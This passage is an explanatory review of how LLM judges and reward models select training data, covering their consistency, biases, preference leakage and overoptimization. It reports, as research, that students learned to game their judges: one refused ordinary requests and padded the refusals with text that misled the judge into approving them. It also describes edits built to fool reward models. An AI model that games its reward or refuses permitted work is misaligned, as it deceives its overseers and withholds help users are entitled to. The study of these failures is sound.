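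In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted only cycles of three. A judge that picked every winner at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Eight small open models averaged 44% when they compared chatbot replies by how engaging they were. Each conversation had six replies, and with one winner per pair, at most eight of the 20 possible triples (40%) can be cycles. The count therefore probably includes cases where A beats B in one presentation order and B beats A in the other.

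### Rewording the instructions or the text

Earlier experiments showed that switching prompts can change a judge's accuracy by more than 20 points. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller changes in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They put typos in five words of the prompt, added three line breaks, or replaced five words with synonyms. Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the same material with each version at temperature 0.

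Item response theory comes from exam design, where it separates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues used it to separate the quality of a response from the effect of the prompt. If a response has quality θ, the probability that it gets a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) is how sharply the judge separates responses above that level from those below it. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β_k, but a response's quality is the same across versions. If α is 2 and β₄ is 0.5, a response of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the prompt raises β₄ to 1, that chance falls to 50%.

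To measure a judge's consistency, the researchers calculated how much the estimated quality varied among responses with the same rating. They did this for each of the four versions of the prompt, then divided the standard deviation of the four figures by their average. They considered a result of up to 0.10 acceptable. GPT-4o scored 0.06 when judging the fluency of summaries, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60. Consistency also depended on the criterion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.03 for the helpfulness of responses but 1.08 for their complexity. No judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

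More detailed instructions usually made ratings more consistent. GPT-4o's result for dialogue naturalness improved from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned before rating. But with the same detailed instructions, reasoning made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria.

This measure can miss a change that matters for filtering. If a typing error raised every rating by one point, the same responses would still be grouped together and the measure would still give a perfect score, but a filter with a fixed cut-off would keep many more examples.

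A judge should also give the same verdict when the wording of a response changes but its meaning does not. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The judges scored school essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes/no verdicts on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often their verdicts were correct, averaged over the four judges.

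| Change to the text | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same text again) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Spacing or indentation | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues concluded that changes in layout do more harm than paraphrasing. That was true of the essays and HarmBench, but paraphrasing did more harm on FORTRESS. The judges were no better on the unchanged essays than on those with a new layout, so layout can't explain their poor results. Most tests used about ten texts, so a single verdict could change a judge's score by ten points. The judges did much worse on a six-point scale than on yes/no questions, which is stronger evidence, although exact agreement is harder with six options.

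### Reliability coefficients that describe the data

Choi and colleagues also calculated each judge's marginal reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates:

ρ = (variance of the estimates) / (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty)

They considered 0.7 acceptable and took a lower value as a sign that the model lacked the basic ability to judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) objects that such a coefficient also depends on how much the responses differ in quality.

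Zhu demonstrated the problem with KR-20, an exam statistic from 1937. KR-20 measures how consistently the questions in a test separate strong candidates from weak ones. If a test has K questions, a share p_j of candidates gets question j right, and their total scores have variance s², then

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. On the 180 answers for which the judge's output was usable, 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong and its KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.522. A judge that made no mistakes would have scored 0.523, so a developer who required 0.7 would have rejected it.

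The match was partly a coincidence, because the judge's mistakes clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. But in simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 for answers of similar quality to 0.68 for answers that varied widely. If a developer has already removed the worst candidates, a coefficient like this will fall even though the judge has not changed.

The results from Choi and colleagues fit this objection. All seven judges had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether dialogue was understandable. When every judge does badly on one criterion, the cause may be the material. For example, nearly all the replies may have been understandable.

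Zhu recommends comparing the judge with reference labels and reporting the two types of error separately. In this test, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. This shows that the judge is too lenient, which a developer can act on.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge that gives every answer a 4 out of 5 has perfectly repeatable scores that don't change with the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt, and it never ranks answers in a cycle. Yet choosing the best answer by its scores is the same as choosing at random. This judge can be detected with Krippendorff's alpha, which is undefined here because the disagreement expected by chance is zero. But a judge that scored answers only by their length would get a perfect alpha of 1. In one study in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), judges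 passed every test with cloned answers but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam to three examiners and 26 language models. All had the official marking rules and a model answer. Agreement (alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models chosen in advance.

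One question accounted for the gap. On the ten essays that answered the other two questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. Three of the remaining essays reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules award 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover this omission. One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these essays an average of at least 5, and none consistently matched the strict examiner.

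The study shows that models can agree on a question that divides qualified people. It can't show how often this happens or whether models generally agree with the majority, because the disputed essays all had the same omission and the minority was one person. Even the difference in alpha is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.76. Still, a developer who relied on a panel of these models would have seen little sign that the rules were unclear. To get the strict interpretation, the developer would have to state it in the instructions.

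### Reward models and reworded text

An ordinary reward model passes several of these tests by design. Its weights are fixed, so the same prompt and response always receive the same score. It scores each response separately, so the order of presentation can't affect the scores. Cycles are impossible, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C.

These guarantees do not extend to every trained evaluator. Some reward models read two responses together, so the order of the responses can affect the verdict. Fine-tuned judges usually generate their ratings as text, which can vary between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that when 12 judges, three of them fine-tuned for the task, rated the same responses ten times, their ratings changed from run to run.

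Reward models can still change their ranking when someone rewords the text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the response pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes were realistic, such as paraphrases and typos. Others were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one.

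The clearest example came from the maths problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently relied partly on the format. The reward model that ranked first on the original benchmark lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Some evaluators did worse than chance after the more misleading changes.

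Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the score a response should have, training minimised

(score of response − s)² + 10 × (score of response − score of paraphrase)²

| RewardBench category | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
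| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new model lost less accuracy when the text changed, even though most of the changes were unlike anything in its training. But it was less accurate on the original text in every category, and in the safety category it was less accurate on the altered text too. Many of the changes are also unlikely to occur in real data. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points.

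The more consistent model was also a better selector. When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses, another language model preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues also trained students on the selected responses, and the new model's student did better. But in a small check limited to responses of nearly equal length, it won only 52% of the time, which could easily be due to chance.

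Neither reWordBench nor the tests by Dev and colleagues applied the same changes to both reward models and untrained prompted judges, so it is unclear which is more stable.

### What random errors do to a filtered dataset

Suppose 2,000 of a developer's 10,000 candidates are good, and the selector gives the wrong verdict at random on a fixed share of candidates. The table shows what the filter keeps when the developer uses one verdict per candidate and when the developer uses the majority of three.

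| Chance of a wrong verdict | Good examples kept | Bad examples kept | Share good, one verdict | Share good, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% | 90% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% | 68% |

The selector has an error rate of only 10%, but almost a third of the filtered data is bad. There are four times as many bad candidates as good ones, so there are more chances to keep a bad example by mistake. If half the candidates had been good, only 10% of the filtered data would be bad.

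The majority of three verdicts is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong and errors in different runs are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

When Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority of three runs on the summaries, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.6%. It would have reached about 89% if its errors had been independent from run to run. The other two judges gained just over two percentage points. Most of the mistakes must have recurred, so the developer would pay for three times as many calls and correct only a small share of the errors. Presenting each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and is useful mainly when the judge strongly prefers one position.

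### Giving consistent judges more weight

A developer with several judges can use their consistency to decide how much to trust each one. Qian and colleagues did this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses i and j have qualities s_i and s_j, the probability that judge k prefers i is

P(judge k prefers i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

A judge gets a low σ_k if its comparisons fit a single ranking and a high one if they often contradict each other. When two responses differ in quality by 1, a judge with a σ_k of 0.5 should prefer the better one 88% of the time, compared with only 62% for a judge with a σ_k of 2. The method estimates the qualities and the σ_k values together, without human labels, so more consistent judges have more influence on the final ranking.

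On a set of news summaries, the weighted ranking from eight small judges had an average correlation of 0.505 with human ratings, compared with 0.494 when the judges had equal weight. But one of the eight, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.504 alone, so the method may be more useful for finding a good judge than for combining several. Judges with a lower σ tended to agree more with people, so σ could help a developer without labels choose a judge.

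The method needs access to the judges' probabilities and many comparisons. Ranking 16 summaries of one article took 240 comparisons per judge for each quality assessed, or 1,920 for all eight. Like Weaver, the method overestimates judges that share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

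## Which of the selector's errors reach the trained model?

Every selector keeps some bad examples and discards some good ones. How much this harms the student depends on how many mistakes there are and on whether they have anything in common. If the mistakes are random, the bad examples that get through are bad in different ways, so the student can't learn a rule from them that applies to new prompts, and the main harm is wasted data. If the selector keeps making the same kind of mistake, the student can learn that pattern and apply it to new prompts.

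Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short in each pair. Choosing at random would keep about 500 long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of prompted judges, found that when people rated two answers as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. At that rate, the judge would keep about 687 long answers. No single choice would be a mistake, since the answers are equally good, but together the choices would teach the trained model to write longer answers.

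### Length and format

Judges differ in how strongly they favour longer responses. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured them 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while two smaller models favoured them about 2 points less than people did.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models and prompted judges for the same five biases. They had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering to the user or vaguer, with as few other changes as possible. Three people compared 100 pairs of original and rewritten responses for each feature. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The three prompted judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed from people most on length and vagueness.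 The judges also chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time.

Some of this bias comes from the labels. In the data used to train the reward models, annotators preferred the response with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when the other response lacked one. A reward model can strengthen such a tendency. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with a reward model's preferences. Further training on examples in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse reduced the average disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

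Attempts to remove a bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a maths problem and a correct one of about the same length, then replaced the correct answer with a version almost three times as long. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often. Used as selectors, these newer models would sometimes keep a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Similarly, in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), balancing the lengths in preference data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

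Fein and colleagues found a related bias against expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A filter with this bias would remove honest statements of uncertainty, leaving the student with training examples that sound more confident.

The preference for length reaches students. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that training on preferences, with or without a reward model, directly causes models to write longer outputs. The effect may be stronger in the small students that developers often train on filtered data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Web filters that favour Wikipedia-like prose could pass on a preference for that style in the same way.

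### Self-preference and related models

When the candidates come from several models, the selector may favour text from some models over others. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. A high score for its own answers doesn't prove self-preference, because a strong model's answers may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and the scores from independent reference judgements.

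Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified a further problem. A judge is most likely to be accused of self-preference when its own answer is worse than the alternative, but those are often questions that it finds difficult. It might choose a bad answer there no matter who wrote it. The researchers checked this by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model:

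excess = P(judge prefers its own bad answer) − P(judge prefers the other model's bad answer)

On open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, but the excess was only 6.8 points. The judge's uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference across the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant after accounting for it. Among Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval, the remaining excess was about zero or slightly negative for those with up to 3 billion parameters but reached 11.9 points for the one with 32 billion.

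A judge may also favour text by other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare responses by models from the same families but of different sizes, so no judge saw its own text. They tested whether a family's responses did better with the judge from that family than with the other three. The table gives the average support for each family, where 50% means its responses won as often as they lost.

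| Family that wrote the responses | Related judge | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families gained from having a related judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for human verdicts on the same pairs did not reduce the effect. A more likely explanation is familiarity, because each token of a related model's text was about twice as predictable to the judges as tokens in other text. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

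Trained evaluators show something similar. Malik and colleagues found that reward models gave slightly higher rankings to responses from models in the same family as their own base model. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also score responses higher or lower for matching the writing styles of particular language models.

These biases can't favour one model over another when a single model wrote all the candidates. They matter more in a pipeline such as *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where a Qwen judge chose among responses from 30 models, some of them also Qwen models.

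### Preference leakage

The evaluation of the trained student can also be distorted if the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of the student on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the students against one another. If a judge favours the student trained on its own answers, the judge's preferences have leaked into the result through the training data.

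For each pair of students, the researchers compared the win rate that a student received from its related judge (W_related) with the average of the win rates it received from the two judges involved (W_average). The leakage score is the mean of this quantity over the two students:

(W_related − W_average) / W_average

If the two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge gave about 62% of the wins to its own student and about 38% to the other judge's student.

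That was the average score for GPT-4o and Gemini on two benchmarks, with Mistral 7B as the student. The score for Llama and Gemini was 16.4%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1%. The pattern was the same with a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B (27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, in the same order). Leakage is therefore common but not universal. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues also varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

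| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's own answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

The second row shows that a preference can persist through an extra generation, since the final student never saw text written by the judge. In a separate test, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the students' responses to remove their distinctive style. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, so the bias does not seem to require recognition.

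In a variation closer to filtering, GPT-4o and Gemini chose between two responses written by the student instead of writing the answers themselves, and the student was trained on their choices with DPO. The score fell to 5.2%. This suggests that a model passes on much more of its preferences by writing training data than by selecting it, though the training method also changed. A developer who filters data with one model and tests the student with a related one can still expect a somewhat inflated score.

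### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Length and style are visible in every response, but a selector can also be wrong about a subject. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined what a student model learns from such errors. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The student scored 1 if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained the student on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 new ones. The graders included an answer key, prompted judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers had chosen.

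A judge's wrong verdicts on single answers barely affected how its student answered new questions. On the training questions, the judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had memorised answers that the judge rewarded. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Using a grader that knew the correct answers led to only about one more correct answer per hundred new questions.

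A lenient judge still did harm, because its student never learned to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained with a lenient Qwen judge and 11 when trained with the answer key. To fix this, Yue and Vance raised the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. The judge then accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it gave 0.96.

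The strict judge rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct answers to training questions about the capitals of former states. The researchers then asked about the capitals of 270 other former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Llama had answered 187 of these questions correctly before training. Afterwards it refused to answer 98% of those 187, but only 1% of the questions about present-day capitals that it had previously answered correctly. It could still answer most of the refused questions, getting 94% right when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

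Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When the grader was an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough to make the student abstain equally often, Llama refused about half of the former-state capitals it had known. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only those twelve by hand.

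| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Known former-state capitals Llama refused | Known former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each cell had only two runs, but the verdicts on all other training questions were the same, so the edited verdicts caused most of the difference. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting all twelve instead of none raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

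A majority vote of five judges did not fix this problem, although it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any of the judges did alone. At the same strictness, the vote still rejected ten of the twelve answers for Llama and eleven for Qwen. The Llama student refused 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Qwen student refused 85%. The judges erred on the same answers, so voting could not correct the error. With a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, neither student lost any of these capitals.

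Yue and Vance also compared different errors by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions.

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejected | 26% |
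| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects right answers on certain kinds of question | 77% to 87% |

An error carries over if the student can detect its pattern in the question or in the form of its own answer. Random errors usually only waste data, but errors with no pattern by subject can still all push the student in the same direction. One answer key was so literal that it rejected over a third of the right answers, across all kinds of question. Trained with this key, Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model refusing everything.

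These experiments used the grader's verdicts as rewards, so applying their results to filtering is an inference. A filter removes a rejected answer but doesn't train the student to avoid it, so the effect could be weaker. The closest parallel would be best-of-n selection in which some candidates are "I don't know". If the selector scored those above correct answers about former states, the training set would fill with refusals on that subject.

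The loss would also be easy to miss, because the strict judges' students refused about as many known answers overall as students trained with equally strict random rejections. Only the subjects of the refusals differed. Yue and Vance recommend counting how many of the untrained model's consistent answers the judge rejects for each kind of question. A developer could run the same check on a filter before training.

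### Students that exploited their judges

In those experiments, the students learned from errors that the judge made on ordinary answers. A student can also discover new kinds of answer that the judge overrates. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained small Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these judges scored directly, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge's scores as rewards to train students with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

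With the judges that did not reason, the students eventually earned nearly the maximum reward while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell. A larger judge delayed this but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, but the best-scoring student had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into approving it. The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected.

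The strategy worked on other judges too. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When reasoning judges were trained without that reasoning, their students got low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Apparently, a small judge was more useful for finding the large judge's weaknesses when it imitated the large judge more closely.

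A filter gives a student less opportunity to do this because it can only choose from existing responses, and an ordinary model rarely writes a refusal designed to score well with a judge. The risk grows if the developer repeats the process and each student writes the candidates for the next round, because a trick that passes the filter once becomes more common among the next candidates.

### Choosing among more candidates

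Even in a single round, a developer can put more pressure on a selector by giving it more candidates. Each score is the response's quality plus some error, so the response with the highest score probably has a favourable error. If quality and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the winner's score is error.

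| Candidates | Quality of the best response | Quality of the chosen response | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The winner's score becomes increasingly inflated, but the winner's actual quality also keeps rising. Well-behaved random error therefore makes selection less effective but not harmful.

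A systematic error is more dangerous. Suppose one response in 500 has a serious flaw that the selector mistakes for excellence. The chance that at least one candidate has the flaw rises from 0.8% with four candidates to 86% with 1,000, so with 1,000 candidates the selector will usually choose a flawed response.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in what became the standard experiment on the subject. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, used them for best-of-n selection, and had the large model score the winners. As n grew, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score continued to rise. The results fitted the formula

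gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α and β depend on the small reward model and its training data. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would be 0.67 with four candidates and 0.99 with 16. It would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 and drop to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues devised the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. The researchers pointed out that normally distributed random error could not explain the drop, so the scores must have had some other kind of error.

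*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, to measure how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of labelled comparisons used to train the reward model. The gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M). By this formula, matching the gain from raising M from 600 to 300,000 would require raising it again to about 1.2 billion. A formula based on ln M fitted almost as well and would require only 150 million, but under either formula, adding data soon becomes an impractical way to support harder selection.

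The same growth pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. Neither study tested a bias shared by the labeller and the small reward model, because the labeller also set the standard. If people and reward models both overrate long answers, for example, longer answers would count as an improvement in this kind of experiment.

Developers who filter generated responses often choose among 4 to 64 candidates, far fewer than the thousands in these experiments. Filtering with a cut-off can be more selective. For example, keeping the top 1% of a web corpus is about as selective as choosing the best of 100. At that level, a page that the classifier badly overrates is more likely to be kept than a page of ordinary quality.

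## Does a more accurate selector produce a better student?

Sceptics agree that a filter should remove spam and nonsense, but doubt that judging the remaining examples more accurately produces a better student. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which a rule that does not judge quality, such as keeping the longest answers or choosing at random, works as well as an elaborate selector. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, for example, students trained with DPO improved most when the pipeline assumed that the larger of two models had written the better response. In *DataComp-LM*, a prompted judge agreed with people more closely than a simple word-based classifier did, but chose worse training data.

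### Keeping the longest answers

*AlpaGasus* filtered the Alpaca examples by ChatGPT's ratings, but *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) proposed the much simpler rule of keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. The resulting model was consistently preferred to one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 hand-picked examples. If selecting by length alone can compete with careful selection, ChatGPT's ratings may have added little.

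One objection is that models used as judges tend to favour long answers, and a student trained on long answers writes long ones. According to the paper, length can't be the main reason for the preference in the comparison with LIMA, because the two students wrote answers of similar length even though LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as those the rule selected. This argument doesn't apply to *AlpaGasus*, whose student wrote shorter answers.

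Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) examined length more closely in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. They calculated four simple measures for every example in two instruction datasets: its total length, the ratio of response length to prompt length, the rarity of the words in the response, and how close the response was to the prompt in meaning. For each measure, they sorted the examples into three groups with about the same number of tokens and trained a separate student on each group.

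The response ratio was the most reliable guide. Students trained on the group with the highest ratios predicted held-out examples better with every dataset and base model tested. Total length was a poor substitute. In the FLAN dataset, 85.5% of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the group with the shortest examples.

Some of the other measures seemed to work only because they overlapped with the response ratio. When the researchers grouped FLAN examples by closeness in meaning, the middle group performed best, but it also held 49.2% of the examples with the highest response ratios. Without those examples, the middle group lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the closest meanings barely changed the results for the response ratio.

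A student learns mainly from predicting the response, so a higher response ratio gives it more to learn from in the same number of tokens. The finding may therefore be as much about quantity as quality. It also comes from single runs on a tenth of the data, and a judge's scores for the students' answers overlapped heavily between groups. Necula and colleagues did not test a prompted judge or a reward model as selectors, so either might still outperform the response ratio.

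### Random choice from large pools

Random selection has also done well against methods designed to find good examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used several such methods to pick 10,000 examples from large instruction datasets, then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on them. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of nearly 6 million. Many published methods did worse than random selection, and they did even worse as the pool grew. The main exceptions were methods that compared numerical representations of the texts. One of these, RDS+, beat random selection and every other method at various selection sizes.

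Random selection works better when more of the pool is good. If 95% of the candidates are good, a perfect selector can raise that share by only five points, but if half are good, it can double the share. Public instruction datasets have usually had some cleaning, unlike raw web crawls. That may be why filters such as fastText produce clear gains on web pages, while many selection methods for instruction data barely outperform random selection, if at all.

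### Filtering answers to reasoning questions

Models often give wrong answers to hard problems, so filtering those answers out should help. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to build training data for reasoning models, tested this in maths, code and science. The researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and sampled 31,600 question–answer pairs from what was left.

In maths, a random sample produced a better student than any filter. A fastText classifier was the best filter for code, and keeping the longest answers was best for science. But in all three subjects, training on all the answers worked about as well as any filter, so the project did not filter them. The comparison was unequal because the unfiltered set was larger and took more compute to train on. A filter that matches that result with half the data still saves money, although in maths random selection saved as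 much.

The project's largest gains came from choosing question sources, filtering questions and choosing the model that wrote the answers. Its results are therefore evidence against filtering answers, but not against selection in general.

*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trained models to reason about images as well as text, also found that filtering lowered performance. The researchers tried removing very short examples and filtering by difficulty, which they estimated from how often a model had answered each question correctly. They attributed both losses to less varied answers and kept all 583,000 examples.

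### Difficulty scores and coverage

A difficulty score estimates how hard an example is for the student, while a quality score estimates how good the example is. The two can conflict. A wrong answer is often hard to predict, so a method that favors difficult examples may select it because it is wrong. Evidence against difficulty scores is therefore weak evidence against judges and reward models, which score quality.

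*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five difficulty scores. One was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. Others measured the model's confidence in the right answer during training, or how much that confidence varied. The researchers used each score to select between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets, then trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the selections. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best method.

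They suspected that the difficulty scores were choosing too narrow a range of examples. To check, they grouped similar examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full dataset (P) with its share of the selection (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if the selection has the same mix of clusters as the full dataset. If three clusters make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the dataset but 90%, 10% and 0% of the selection, the divergence is about 0.12. Random selection always had the lowest average divergence. Across methods and selection sizes, accuracy tended to be lower when divergence was higher, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

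This suggested a method that ignores difficulty. The researchers divided the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted, then took one example at random from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this method did about as well as random selection. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied collection. The table shows OLMo's scores on general knowledge (MMLU), hard reasoning problems (BBH) and coding (HumanEval).

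| Selection method | MMLU, 1% of data | BBH, 1% | HumanEval, 1% | MMLU, 25% of data | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
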